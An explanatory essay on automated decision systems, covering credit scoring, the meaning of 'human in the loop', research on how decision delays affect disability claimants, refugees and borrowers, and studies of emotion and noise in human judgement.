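# Fast algorithmic decisions that ignore emotion and context, and how to keep people in the loop

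## What do these systems decide, and what do they leave out?

A decision algorithm is a computer procedure that turns recorded facts about a case into a score, a recommendation or a decision. Lenders use them to grant or refuse credit, recruiters to pick candidates from a database, and employment offices to choose which jobseekers get a training course. Others help to place refugees or estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The person whose case is being decided, such as a borrower, jobseeker or defendant, is called the decision subject. Many of these procedures end in a yes or no, which a computer can produce in seconds.

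Credit scoring is the clearest example of how these systems work. Lenders had used it for decades to assess applicants for credit cards and car loans. *Credit scoring and small business loans* (Feldman, 1997), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, described how the method was spreading to small firms.

### One loan application

Suppose a bakery owner asks a bank for $40,000 to buy a second oven. Under the older procedure, she met a loan officer and handed over financial statements, a business plan and other records. Feldman writes that the officer could take many days to read them, and that the borrower's "character" could play a large part in the result. American Banker's *Building Business on Quick Lending Decisions* adds that the officer pulled a credit report by hand, judged the risk and, on bigger loans, usually needed approval from a supervisor or credit committee. The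 whole process took hours at best, often days, and sometimes a week or more. Much of that was waiting, but American Banker's *Credit Scoring* cites a study by the Business Banking Board, a Washington organisation, that put the processing of a traditionally underwritten loan at more than 12.5 hours.

A bank that scores its applicants collects far less information. It relies mainly on the owner's record at a credit bureau, a company that keeps histories of people's borrowing, because analysts had found that the owner's personal score predicts well whether the business will repay. The bank may add the type of business and data from a business credit bureau. Before the baker applied, a developer had worked out which characteristics of past borrowers best predicted repayment and had given each one a numerical weight. The computer adds up the weights that apply to her, and the total is the algorithm's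 estimate of how likely an outcome is, in this case repayment. In an invented example, she starts at 500, gains 110 points for never having missed a payment and 55 for using little of her available credit, and loses 15 for two recent credit applications, which gives her a score of 650. The bureau scores Feldman describes, from the firm Fair, Isaac, ran from about 300 to about 900, and a higher number meant a safer borrower.

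Feldman insists that lenders, not scoring systems, approve or reject applicants. A lender does this when it sets a threshold, the score at which the decision switches from no to yes. A bank with a threshold of 640 lends to the baker, while one with a threshold of 660 turns her down on the same facts. Each lender has to choose its threshold according to the risk it is willing to bear.

Some systems use more than one cutoff. Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, suggested a light human review for mortgage applicants with credit scores above 660, a full review for those between 620 and 660, and approval only with great caution below 620. If the baker applied for a mortgage, her score of 650 would call for a full human review. A rule that makes the algorithm pass a case to a person instead of deciding it is called a deferral.

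Adding up the score and comparing it with the threshold takes seconds. Reading the file and forming a view of it took days, and scoring saves that time by leaving most of the file unread. Decisions on loans to small firms take minutes or hours instead of days and weeks, according to a summary of a paper on FinDev Gateway (2000), an online library on financial inclusion.

According to deBanked's *Only 10% of Banks Have a Credit-Scoring System* (2024), only 3% of American banks approve small business loans automatically by score, and fewer than 1% would do so for a loan of $250,000. Yet 30% can approve a small, simple business loan within one business day, and 75% can within five. A process that involves people need not be slow, so comparing automation with the slowest manual lenders exaggerates how much time it saves.

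At the other extreme, the lending platform Upstart said in May 2026 that more than 90% of its loans were fully automated, with no human intervention on its part. Even there, completing a loan involves more than the decision. PYMNTS's *Upstart Loan Originations Jump 50% as It Preps Bank Launch* reports the company's claim that it closes a home equity credit line in six days, where traditional banks often need weeks or months.

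### What "ignoring emotion and context" can mean

The complaint that such decisions ignore emotion and context runs together several different things.

Ignoring emotion can mean that the decider has no feelings. A loan officer may feel uneasy about the baker's plan, which is an integral emotion because the decision itself causes it. He may also be irritable after a bad journey to work, which is an incidental emotion because its cause is unrelated to the decision. A scorecard has neither, so the baker's file scores 650 whenever it is assessed. The paper in FinDev Gateway's library counts this as an advantage, because scoring eliminates the variation in how loan officers assess risk over time. It also claims that scoring removes human bias from lending, but this does not follow, because people choose the facts that go into a scorecard, and any biased weight is applied to every applicant.

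A different complaint is that the feelings of the decision subject carry no weight. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, take employment services as their example. An algorithm predicts a jobseeker's chances from features such as age, gender and care duties, and then recommends an action, for instance paying for a course. The prediction might be the probability that she finds work within three months. If what the office really cares about is a lasting job, that probability is a proxy, a measurable quantity optimised in place of the thing that matters. Whoever introduces the system picks the algorithm A with the highest value of

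F(A) = g(A) + w₁ρ₁(A) + … + wₖρₖ(A)

Here g is the main objective, each ρ is a statistic about society, such as the change in unemployment among women, and each w is the importance attached to that statistic. A jobseeker's humiliation at a refusal, or her eagerness for the course, affects the choice of algorithm only if someone includes it as a term. The office could record her feelings in full and still choose the same algorithm.

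The complaint may instead be about missing facts. Say the baker has just signed a contract to supply a hotel. The contract is described in her business plan, but Feldman points out that a lender who uses scoring can grant a loan without seeing a plan or a financial statement. Her contract is context, meaning a fact that bears on the right decision but is not in the algorithm's input. Tschiatschek and colleagues model this gap formally. In their model, a person's full state gives rise to observed features, which the algorithm receives, and to everything else about the person, which it does not. Some of this other information is left out on purpose, since it can include attributes such as race or gender that the institution is not allowed to process.

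Private information is the part of the context that a human decision-maker can see and the algorithm cannot. It is the usual reason for wanting a person involved, but it can also make decisions less fair. Tschiatschek and colleagues note that a human decider may use these unrecorded facts deliberately, to supply what the algorithm lacked, or unconsciously, through prejudice about race or gender. An officer who meets the baker learns about the hotel, but he also notices her accent and age. All of these could affect the old judgement of "character".

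These complaints need different answers. If a lender is missing a fact, it can ask for it, though that takes time. Giving weight to a jobseeker's distress requires people to decide what the system should aim for, which more data won't settle. A system's lack of moods may not need fixing.

### Where the person stands

The usual terms for a person's role in an automated decision are "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". A human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, a recommender system shows the recruiter a list of candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters can use or skip the list and can search a database of more than 180,000 CVs by hand, and they decide whom to contact. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) class this as human in the loop because recruiters take part from the reading of the job advertisement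 onwards and are responsible for the final list.

A human on the loop watches while the system runs and can intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines this as a process that by default produces decisions without the person, who can still intervene to prevent, modify or override a decision or the process itself. The paper compares such a person to a switch, as opposed to a gate through which every decision has to pass. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, gives the example of a fraud detector whose decisions staff can override afterwards.

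When humans are out of the loop, they take no part while the system runs. The 2020 model governance framework from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) gives the example of a system that suggests products to shoppers based on their profiles.

The *Guideline* puts an automated credit decision on the loop if people can override it afterwards, and out of the loop if they cannot. The two cases may have the same facts, score and threshold, and differ only in how the organisation around them is set up. Upstart's 90% therefore doesn't show which position its loans fall into, since a partner bank's staff might have been able to reverse a loan that nobody at Upstart touched.

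Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, also describe a person "over the loop", who sets the objectives and reviews aggregate performance but doesn't rule on single cases. Tschiatschek and colleagues describe a similar role, the "strategic decision-maker", who chooses the algorithm and its aims, while the "practical decision-maker" settles each case. The PDPC, however, treats "over the loop" as another name for "on the loop".

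A reviewer is anyone who checks an algorithm's output and can change it, and an override is a human decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation. Reviewers can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or the opposite, algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is the better guide. Kaya and Bogers cite a study by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI. This comes close to algorithm aversion, but lower trust is a mistake only where the AI's advice was at least as good.

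### Why critics distrust the phrase

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop", often offered as a reassurance, should reassure nobody. They quote a typical definition, which says the approach keeps human input in the decision process "at some level", and call it practically meaningless. That definition would cover both a clerk who confirms hundreds of refusals without reading them and a doctor who examines every patient and glances at the software afterwards.

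The word "loop" is part of the trouble. In engineering, a control loop carries information from sensors to a controller and instructions back to a machine, and a person in the loop steers. In ordinary speech, keeping a colleague in the loop means keeping her informed, usually without expecting her to do anything. Wilson and colleagues observe that a system for deciding cases lacks the return path of a control loop, so the phrase suggests control but promises only that people will be informed.

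Part of the confusion over "human-in-the-loop" comes from the term's history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to separate traditions: in aviation the person must prevent unintended harm, in autonomous weapons the person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the person's responses are used to train the model further. Using people's responses for training does not protect the person a decision is about. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes the name "AI-in-the-loop" for many systems now called human-in-the-loop, because people still make the main decisions and the software only advises. The name affects what evaluators measure. When a system is called human-in-the-loop, they tend to test the model's accuracy, although the likelier danger is that people misread its advice or rely on it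 too much.

Tschiatschek and colleagues find that much of the research on algorithmic decisions also fails to specify the human's role, or even whether the human can change the outcome. In a 2022 article quoted by Wilson and colleagues, Ben Green objects to the "uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He warns that oversight policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape responsibility for the harm. Legal duties can also depend on whether a person took part in the decision, which gives institutions a reason to claim that someone did.

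Reviewers may still be useful, but the label is uninformative without a statement of what the person sees, when they can intervene and whether intervening changes anything. Kaya and Bogers' account of Jobindex provides much of this information by describing what the recruiter receives, may ignore and finally decides.

People who agree on all these definitions still disagree about whether speed helps. Feldman expected scoring to make loans cheaper for borrowers with good records but more expensive for some of those whose scores sent them to a full human review, because fewer applicants would share the review's fixed costs. People also disagree about whether yes-or-no optimisation fits the choice. A lender can adjust the price of a loan, which isn't possible with a place on a training course. In 1997 Wells Fargo was charging its higher-risk small business borrowers about 17.25%, or 8.75 percentage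 points above the prime rate, where another bank might have refused them. A third disagreement is over whether the human reviewer should catch the algorithm's errors, supply private information or answer for the result. Tschiatschek and colleagues show that this role must be specified, because a reviewer who is free to change any decision leaves whoever chose the algorithm with no control over what it achieves.

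## Do faster decisions leave people better off?

Speed is often the main selling point of a decision algorithm. In *Decision Time*, Susser (2022) questions whether getting an answer sooner always leaves people better off. He argues that speed, while not bad in itself, is never neutral, because changing how fast an institution decides can change how accurate, fair and open to challenge its decisions are. He separates four aspects of speed: duration, timing, frequency and lived time.

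### Four aspects of speed

Duration is the time it takes to reach a judgement. COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, produces its score instantly from a long questionnaire. But the conduct being judged also takes time, and a quick judgement can come before the conduct is complete. Susser imagines a social media post that reads "You bastard! I'm gonna kill you!!" and looks like a threat. Later posts might show that the recipient was a friend who had lured the sender to a surprise party. A filter that removes the first post within a second can't take the later ones into account.

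This differs from the missing context in the baker's loan application, because her contract with the hotel already existed and the lender could have asked about it. If the hotel weren't going to sign until next week, neither a question today nor a better model would reveal the contract, and the lender would have to wait. Susser concedes that waiting doesn't always work, since friends may never spell out what they both know. He also points out that a hasty removal can end a conversation that would have resolved itself, in which case the evidence that the removal was wrong never appears.

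Timing means whether an institution steps in before or after an act. A bank's fraud detector can stop a suspicious payment while it is under way, whereas a slower check could only investigate it later. Blocking an act prevents harm, but it also enforces badly written rules without exception. Susser takes this worry from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who argued that near-perfect enforcement locks in a rule's mistakes.

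How often a judgement is made matters more in some cases than in others. Checking a driver's speed more often only catches more speeding. But a credit score is meant to sum up someone's conduct over years, and Susser writes that credit bureaus used to update scores roughly once a month and now adjust them constantly. A borrower who makes a mistake therefore has less time to correct it before it counts against her.

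Lived time is how the decision subject experiences all this. Susser suspects, though he says he can only speculate, that people need time to understand a decision before they can accept or contest it. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies, with 1,928 participants, on the related question of how speed affects people who use predictions. In one study, participants imagined that they were university admissions officers and rated predictions of students' success, some of which had supposedly come "immediately" and others "after a long pause". They rated a colleague's slow predictions as more accurate than quick ones, and an algorithm's quick predictions as more accurate than slow ones, though the differences were small. Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases, but they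 thought that prediction was hard for people and easy for machines. Since they had no evidence that speed and accuracy were connected, their trust is a poor guide to whether speed helps anyone. To find that out, researchers have to follow what happens to people after the decision.

### What waiting costs disability applicants

Some of the best evidence on delay comes from human decisions. In *Does Delay Cause Decay?*, Autor, Maestas and colleagues (2015) followed just over a million people who received a first decision in 2005 on their application for Social Security Disability Insurance, the American benefit for workers who can no longer work. Applicants who earn more than about $1,000 a month while waiting will be denied, so most don't work until they get a decision.

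Comparing people who waited a long time with people who didn't would make long waits look less harmful than they are, because the most severely ill applicants often get a quick approval and are also the least able to work afterwards. Autor and colleagues avoided this problem by using the way local offices assign claims. After allowing for a few characteristics that offices use to sort cases, such as terminal illness, applicants were assigned to examiners by chance. Examiners took just under three months on average, but some were consistently slower than others. A slow examiner (at the 90th percentile) took 1.9 months longer than a fast one (at the 10th). Slow examiners approved about the same share of claims as fast ones, so similar applicants had similar chances of approval but different waits.

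Among applicants whom the first examiner approved, each extra month of waiting cut later employment by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points, or 4 to 5%, and annual earnings by $130 to $240. The effect on employment persisted six years after the application. Among all applicants, including those refused, an extra month cut employment by 0.47 points and annual earnings by $133 three years after the first decision. By the sixth year, the employment effect had shrunk by about half and was no longer statistically significant, though the recession that began in 2008 makes the later years hard to interpret.

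Benefits can't begin until five months after the disability starts. Applicants may not do substantial work during those months, however quickly the examiner decides, so a delay within that period doesn't reduce their chance to work. Autor and colleagues used this rule as a further check. They found no measurable effect of delays within the five months, while each month of delay after that cut employment two years later by 0.53 points. If slow examiners had harmed applicants in some other way, the harm should have shown up in both periods.

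The whole process, including appeals, took 14.1 months on average. Autor and colleagues estimate that it lowered long-run employment by 3.1 percentage points among people who ended up with benefits and by 2.4 percentage points among those who didn't. These totals are less certain than the monthly figures because they extrapolate from differences of about two months between examiners to a period of more than a year.

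The study measures the gain from a shorter wait when the approval rate stays the same. It doesn't show that fast examiners decided as well as slow ones, because two examiners can approve the same share of claims but choose different people. A faster algorithm would bring that gain only if its errors didn't cancel it out.

### Does the harm come from the wait or from the rules?

Refugees who wait longer for an asylum decision are also less likely to have work afterward. *When lives are put on hold* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Lawrence, 2016) studied asylum applications made in Switzerland between 1994 and 2004, 17,360 of them according to the website Economics Observatory. An additional year of waiting lowered employment by 3 to 5 percentage points in the year after a person received refugee status, as summarized in *Limbo or Leverage?* (Åslund, Engdahl and Rosenqvist, 2022). Cutting the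 wait by 66 days, or 10%, would be worth more than 5 million Swiss francs in lower benefits and higher tax revenue, according to a rough calculation reported in *Shorter asylum procedures reduce unemployment* (2016), a release from the Swiss National Science Foundation. The sample included only people whose claims succeeded within five years of arrival, as the Immigration Policy Lab's *Lives on Hold* explains, so the result doesn't cover applicants whom Switzerland turned away.

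Åslund and colleagues studied a surge in applications in Sweden during 2014 that more than doubled processing times within a few months, from around 180 days. People who applied slightly later waited far longer but otherwise looked much like earlier applicants. Each added month of waiting cut total earnings by 7.5% over the first two years after application and by 2.3% over the first four.

A longer wait could leave people worse off in two ways. It might harm them, through anxiety or lost skills, or it might only delay when they can start building a life. Suppose two refugees apply on the same day and one gets her residence permit a month earlier. Two years after applying, she is likely to be ahead because she has had the permit for an extra month, even if the wait did the other no lasting harm. To separate the two effects, researchers can measure outcomes from the date of the decision rather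 than the application.

When Åslund and colleagues counted from that date, people who had waited longer did somewhat better, with higher earnings, a greater chance of starting an advanced language course and no sign of worse health. So the loss in Sweden came from people starting later. Hvidtfeldt, Schultz-Nielsen and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion about Denmark in *An estimate of the effect of waiting time in the Danish asylum system*. An extra year of waiting cut later employment there by 3.2 percentage points, mostly because refugees entered the labour market later.

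If most of the harm comes from what people must put off while they wait, a government can reduce it without deciding faster, by letting them work in the meantime. Autor and colleagues suggest that disability applicants might keep more of their ability to work if the rules let them earn more during the process. Marbach, Hainmueller and Hangartner (2018), in *The long-term impact of employment bans on the economic integration of refugees*, used a German court ruling that shortened the work ban for new asylum seekers, and concluded that such bans do lasting damage. But permission to work may not be enough. Sweden exempted more than 25,000 asylum seekers from needing a work permit in 2015, but official figures showed only 494 employed people among those with the right to work. People could join the main integration programme, which included language teaching and subsidised jobs, only once they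 had a residence permit.

### Quick refusals and slow appeals

A fast first decision can still lead to a long wait. Susser uses the term "displacement" for cases where an institution saves time on the first decision but spends it later on appeals. For example, social media companies automated the removal of posts, made many mistakes, and then had to build slow procedures for users who objected.

The disability figures show how long the second wait can be. A first decision came just under four months after filing, on average, but people who appealed or applied again waited about 28 months in all. Of the applicants refused at first, 64% continued their claim, nearly all by appealing, and 70% of those who appealed won at the next stage.

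Suppose a new procedure saves every applicant two months but wrongly refuses some people whom the old one would have approved. Each of these applicants then appeals, which adds 24 months. The average wait falls only if they make up fewer than one in 12 of all applicants, since 2 ÷ 24 is 1/12. This calculation leaves out the cost of the appeals and the people who give up.

An institution that measures only the first stage won't notice any of this. Susser cites Virginia Eubanks's account of how Indiana automated welfare enrolment. The contract made the call centres' response time a key measure of performance, but not the accuracy of their decisions, so staff had a reason to close cases early.

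### A delay that reduced defaults

In some cases the wait itself seems to help. *Too Fast, Too Furious?* (Burlando, Kuhn and Prina, 2023) studied 11,512 small loans from an online lender in Mexico. The loans were for about $75 to $150, ran for 7 to 30 days and carried annual interest and fees of up to 478.8%. Borrowers failed to repay about 27% of them.

Applicants learned in a single online session whether the lender had provisionally approved their loan. Staff then processed the application, calling new customers to verify their identity, and put it in a queue. Two to four times a day, at no fixed hour, an employee sent the whole queue to the bank, which paid everyone in it at once. Someone whose application just missed a batch had to wait for the next one. Borrowers didn't know about the batches, so they couldn't time their applications to catch one.

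Two people might apply at 2.00 and 2.30 in the afternoon. If the employee sends off the queue soon after the first application is ready, the first borrower may have the money that day and the second the next morning. The two are otherwise alike, so comparing many such pairs shows the effect of the delay. The lender's records didn't show the cutoffs, so Burlando and colleagues reconstructed the batches from payments sent within seconds of one another and took the last application in each batch as the approximate cutoff. They dropped applications from the 20 minutes after each cutoff because these included too many slow-to-process applications from weaker borrowers.

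Missing a batch added 9.81 hours to the wait, roughly doubling it, and raised the share of loans repaid by 5.6 percentage points. The default rate was about 27%, so this is a 21% fall in defaults. In a plain comparison of quick and slow loans, the slower ones were repaid slightly less often. But riskier applications may also take longer to process, so the batches are needed to separate the effect of waiting from the effect of risk. The effect was clear for repeat customers. It was similar in size for first-time customers, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

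Burlando and colleagues considered whether the delay simply drove bad borrowers away, but found that delayed applicants were no more likely to cancel. They think it more likely that people changed their minds about how to use the money. Someone who wants $100 for a bet tonight may decide against it by morning, or may have to explain the loan to a spouse. Consistent with this, repayment improved among married borrowers whose delay ran overnight, but not when the money still came the same day. Nobody observed what the borrowers bought, however, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

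The lender gained from the delay. In a hypothetical example, it lends $100 and is owed $130. If 73% of borrowers repay, it collects about $95 per loan and loses money, but if 78.6% repay, it collects about $102. Burlando and colleagues also found no sign that delayed customers borrowed less from the lender afterwards.

The researchers call the delay's effect on borrowers' welfare ambiguous. A borrower who avoids default keeps her credit record and her access to future loans. But the delay may have left some people unable to meet an urgent need or made them miss a profitable opportunity. Others may have repaid by borrowing from a different lender, which would leave them deeper in debt even though the first lender recorded fewer defaults. The drop in defaults was largest among people with good credit scores, who could most easily have borrowed elsewhere. The study also covers only one lender,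 with very expensive loans and many defaults, and even its delayed borrowers usually had the money within a day. It therefore gives little reason to delay the baker's loan for her oven.

### Deciding quickly and acting slowly

In the Mexican study, the delay came between approval and payment, which shows that a lender can decide quickly and pay later. It could tell an applicant "yes" within a minute and pay her the next morning. The study doesn't show that slower judgement picks better borrowers, because the lender assessed each borrower as quickly as before and with no more information.

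A quick decision can also be followed by slow action. In Sweden in 2014, refugees living in housing provided by the migration agency waited another 129 days on average between receiving a residence permit and settling in a municipality. An algorithm that decided asylum claims in seconds would not have shortened that wait. In the disability programme, the slow decision did little damage to benefit payments, because successful applicants could receive up to 17 months of back-dated money, but they couldn't get back the months out of work.

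A pause before acting is most useful when the action is hard to undo. Susser describes lenders who fit cars with a device that disables them the moment a borrower misses a payment. The computer could detect the missed payment just as quickly and give the borrower a week to pay or explain. Lenders use the device mainly on borrowers with poor credit, while those with better scores get extra time without asking for it. Facebook also reserved the slower process for privileged users. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal revealed that trained staff reviewed posts by politicians and celebrities that the company's systems had flagged before any were removed, while ordinary users had no such protection.

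### When is a review worth the wait?

A review pays if the harm it can be expected to prevent is worth more than the wait plus the reviewer. In symbols, it pays when

q × h > d × c + r

where h is the cost of the harm, q is the amount by which review lowers its probability, d is the number of days the review takes, c is the cost of each day's wait and r is the cost of the reviewer.

Suppose a wrong decision would do $5,000 of harm and a review lowers the chance of it by 2 percentage points. The review is then worth 0.02 × $5,000 = $100. A three-day review that costs $20 per day of waiting plus $25 for the reviewer costs $85 in total, so it is worth doing. If waiting costs $30 a day, the total is $115 and it would be better to decide at once, even though the algorithm is just as accurate and the reviewer just as skilled. The break-even point is $25 a day.

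The disability study gives a rough idea of how much a day's delay can cost. Among applicants approved at the first decision, a month's delay cut annual earnings by $130 to $240. Over the five years for which Autor and colleagues report results, that adds up to $650 to $1,200, or about $22 to $40 for each day of delay, a range that includes $25. A wrong refusal would also do such an applicant far more than $5,000 of harm if it delayed her approval by two years while she appealed, so a three-day review could still be worthwhile.

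The harm from each day's delay, c, isn't always constant. For disability applicants it was close to zero during the first five months, when they couldn't have worked anyway. A baker whose hotel contract lapses on Friday may be unharmed by a wait until Thursday but lose the contract if the wait lasts until Saturday. For some of the Mexican borrowers, c may even have been negative because the wait did them good, in which case a delay would be worthwhile even without a reviewer. The formula also assumes that there is time to wait and that the reviewer isn't too rushed to find the error. The first assumption fails for markets and AI agents that act faster than people can follow.

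Whether a decision gets reviewed depends largely on which costs the decision-maker bears. If the baker bears the $5,000 harm and the cost of waiting, and the bank pays only the reviewer, a review costs the bank $25 and brings it nothing. The bank will skip the review even when waiting costs $20 a day and the review is worth having. A public office that has to pay for its mistakes but not for its applicants' time will make the opposite error. It compares the review's $100 benefit with its $25 cost, and orders the review even when waiting costs $30 a day and the applicants would be better off with an immediate answer.

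## Are judgements better when emotion is left out?

A review is worthwhile only if the reviewer improves the decision, and human reviewers, unlike algorithms, have feelings. There is fairly good evidence that incidental emotion, such as a loan officer's irritation after a bad journey, distorts decisions. It is harder to establish whether integral emotion, such as his unease about the baker's plan, improves them.

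### Clinicians against formulas

In a 1954 book, the American psychologist Paul Meehl drew attention to a narrower question. If a clinician and a formula use the same facts to predict whether a patient will relapse, which is right more often? The clinician thinks the facts over and may discuss them with colleagues, while the formula combines them by fixed arithmetic, as the baker's scorecard does.

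In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies covering many kinds of prediction and found that formulas were almost always at least as accurate as people. The formula did clearly better in 64 studies and about equally well in another 64. People did clearly better in only eight, which Grove and Meehl attributed to chance and to people having information that the formula lacked.

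In 2000, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues that statistically pooled the results of many studies, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. If a clinician predicted 60 cases out of 100 correctly, a formula would get about 66. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6 to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate, which still favours the formula if it is cheaper. Experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones.

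These studies didn't measure anyone's feelings, so they can't show that emotion was to blame. A calm clinician would still lose accuracy by giving work history inconsistent weight from one patient to the next. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview, where a patient's charm or distress would show. This hints that contact with the person matters, but an interview also supplies plenty of irrelevant detail that has nothing to do with emotion.

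### Equal cases and unequal decisions

Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases. Two people may decide differently, or one person may decide differently from day to day. Bias is an error that goes in the same direction every time. Averages can hide noise. The disability examiners, for example, approved similar shares of claims but may have approved different people.

Suppose the baker's true chance of default is 10%, and three loan officers put it at 4%, 10% and 16%. Their average is correct, so as a group they have no bias, but two of them are six points out. A common way to measure error is to square each miss and take the average, which gives

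mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. For the officers this comes to 0 + 24 = 24. A scorecard that always says 13% has a bias of three points and no noise, so its error is 9. By this measure the scorecard is much better, although it never gives the right figure.

A consistent method can still produce the wrong decision. If the bank refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 12%, it will reject the baker every time it uses the scorecard, while two of the three officers would lend to her. But the bank can discover the scorecard's bias by comparing its predictions with later defaults, and then subtract three points from each prediction. No fixed correction would work for the officers' judgements, though averaging several independent opinions would help.

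Noise in court rulings can rarely be measured directly, because two judges seldom decide the same case separately. *The Judge Variable* (2025) says that giving judges identical files and comparing their answers has proven impractical, because judges tend to take offence at the suggestion that they are inconsistent. The paper instead trains a separate machine-learning model on each judge's past rulings and compares the models' predictions for the same case. In French child custody appeals, these individual models predicted rulings better than a general model trained on many judges. This suggests that judges have stable habits of their own, although a model may also pick up differences in the cases each judge receives.

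### After a football defeat

Emotion unrelated to the case is one possible source of noise in judgements. Eren and Mocan (2018), in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, studied every juvenile court decision in one American state between 1996 and 2012, and compared sentences after different results by a prominent college football team. Judges gave longer sentences in the week after the team unexpectedly lost. A defeat in a game expected to be close had no effect, and neither did an unexpected win.

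A surprise result in a game doesn't affect how serious the following week's cases are, so the obvious explanation is the judges' disappointment. The effect was also larger among judges who had earned their bachelor's degrees at the team's university, as we would expect if disappointment is the cause.

Surprise wins didn't shorten sentences to offset the longer ones after defeats, and Eren and Mocan found that the added punishment fell on black defendants. A bad mood can therefore produce bias as well as noise. The case for leaving emotion out is about as strong as it gets here, since nobody would defend a longer sentence because a football team lost.

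### Were the judges really hungry?

The most famous study of judges' moods is less reliable. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. Danziger and colleagues cautiously suggested that making repeated decisions had tired the judges. Popular accounts attributed the pattern to hunger.

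That explanation works only if similar cases come up early and late in a session. Mind Hacks' *rational judges not extraneous factors in decisions* (2016) cites a reply in the same journal, according to which the order was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer tended to go last, and they were less likely to win parole no matter when the board heard them.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed by simulation that the length of the hearings could also create the pattern. Favourable rulings took longer than refusals. Suppose six minutes remain before lunch, and a refusal usually takes five minutes and a release seven. If the judge can guess the outcome of a case from its file, he or she will start a likely refusal now and leave a likely release until after lunch. The last ruling before lunch will then nearly always be a refusal, and the first one after it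 will often be a release, even if hunger has no influence. In Glöckner's simulation, this small amount of planning produced a drop similar in size to the real one.

Hunger or tiredness may still have played some part, but we can't tell from the figures how much. Guarding against them takes little effort in any case. Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, recalls being taught in her training as a new judge to watch for both (Norton and Rapoport, 2025). A court could also hear its cases in random order, which would be fairer and would allow a proper test of whether hunger and tiredness affect decisions.

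### The Iowa Gambling Task

Research on patients who had lost part of their emotion suggests that emotion can help people make good decisions. Antonio Damasio, Antoine Bechara and their colleagues at the University of Iowa studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that helps to connect emotion with choice. The patients' intelligence and memory were largely intact, but they made ruinous decisions about money, work and other people.

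The researchers tested them with a card game, now known as the Iowa Gambling Task. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and faces four decks. She turns over one card at a time from any deck, without knowing that the game will end after 100 cards. Every card from decks A and B pays $100, and every card from C and D pays $50. Some cards also carry a penalty, and the penalties in A and B are much larger. Over ten cards, A or B pays $1,000 but takes back $1,250, a net loss of $250. C or D pays $500 and takes back $250, a net gain of $250.

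In an experiment published in 1997, the researchers stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask players what they understood about it. They also measured tiny changes in sweating, a sign of emotional arousal. Healthy players began to sweat before reaching for a bad deck, and started to avoid those decks before they could explain why. The patients showed no such reaction and kept choosing the bad decks, some even after they had worked out which decks were bad.

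Damasio's group explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis. According to this theory, past gains and losses leave behind bodily reactions, which later return and steer a person away from a bad option. Without these reactions, a person may know a choice is bad and make it anyway.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that healthy players chose well before they knew which decks were better. The original questions were broad, so players might have known more than they reported. When Maia and McClelland asked detailed questions about each deck, players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, and they often knew this before they acted on it. Conscious knowledge could therefore explain their choices without an unconscious warning.

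Bechara, Damasio and colleagues pointed out in their reply, *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), that this repetition had included neither patients nor skin measurements. It did not refute the most striking result, that some patients understood the game and still lost. But that result could have explanations other than missing feelings. The bad decks pay well at first, so players have to unlearn an early preference for them, and the brain damage may impair this. The sweating might also result from knowing that a deck is risky and have no influence on the choice.

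Even if the theory is right, it concerns how human brains turn knowledge into action. A computer can do this without a bodily response such as sweating. A simple program could sample all four decks, keep a running average for each and pick the deck with the highest. With enough cards, it would find that A and B lose an average of $25 a card and that C and D gain $25. The patients' results are a reason not to ask loan officers or judges to suppress all feeling, since this might make them worse at their jobs, but they don't show that a decision algorithm needs emotions.

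### What a feeling can reveal

The program can do without feelings because someone has told it what counts as winning. In an employment office, deciding what counts as success is the hard part. Suppose a jobseeker cries when an official refuses her a training course. Her distress may suggest that she would work unusually hard on the course, which is relevant to the algorithm's prediction. It may also show that a refusal would harm her more than it would harm most people, which matters even if the prediction is perfect. The official's own discomfort may help him notice that a rule is producing a result its makers never intended.

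On this view, integral emotion carries information about what is at stake. An official who felt nothing might never ask why the refusal mattered so much. Once he has asked, though, the office can record much of the answer. If the course is her last chance before she loses her home, for example, the office can add housing to the facts it collects and decide how much weight to give it.

Feelings are an unreliable guide to these facts, because they respond to whatever is in front of us. The official sees the woman crying, but not the person further down the list who would lose the place if he gave it to her. A jobseeker who hides her distress may need the course just as badly. Bail judges can also overreact to a striking event. A feeling is therefore a better reason to look into a case than to decide it one way.

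### Sympathy against precedent

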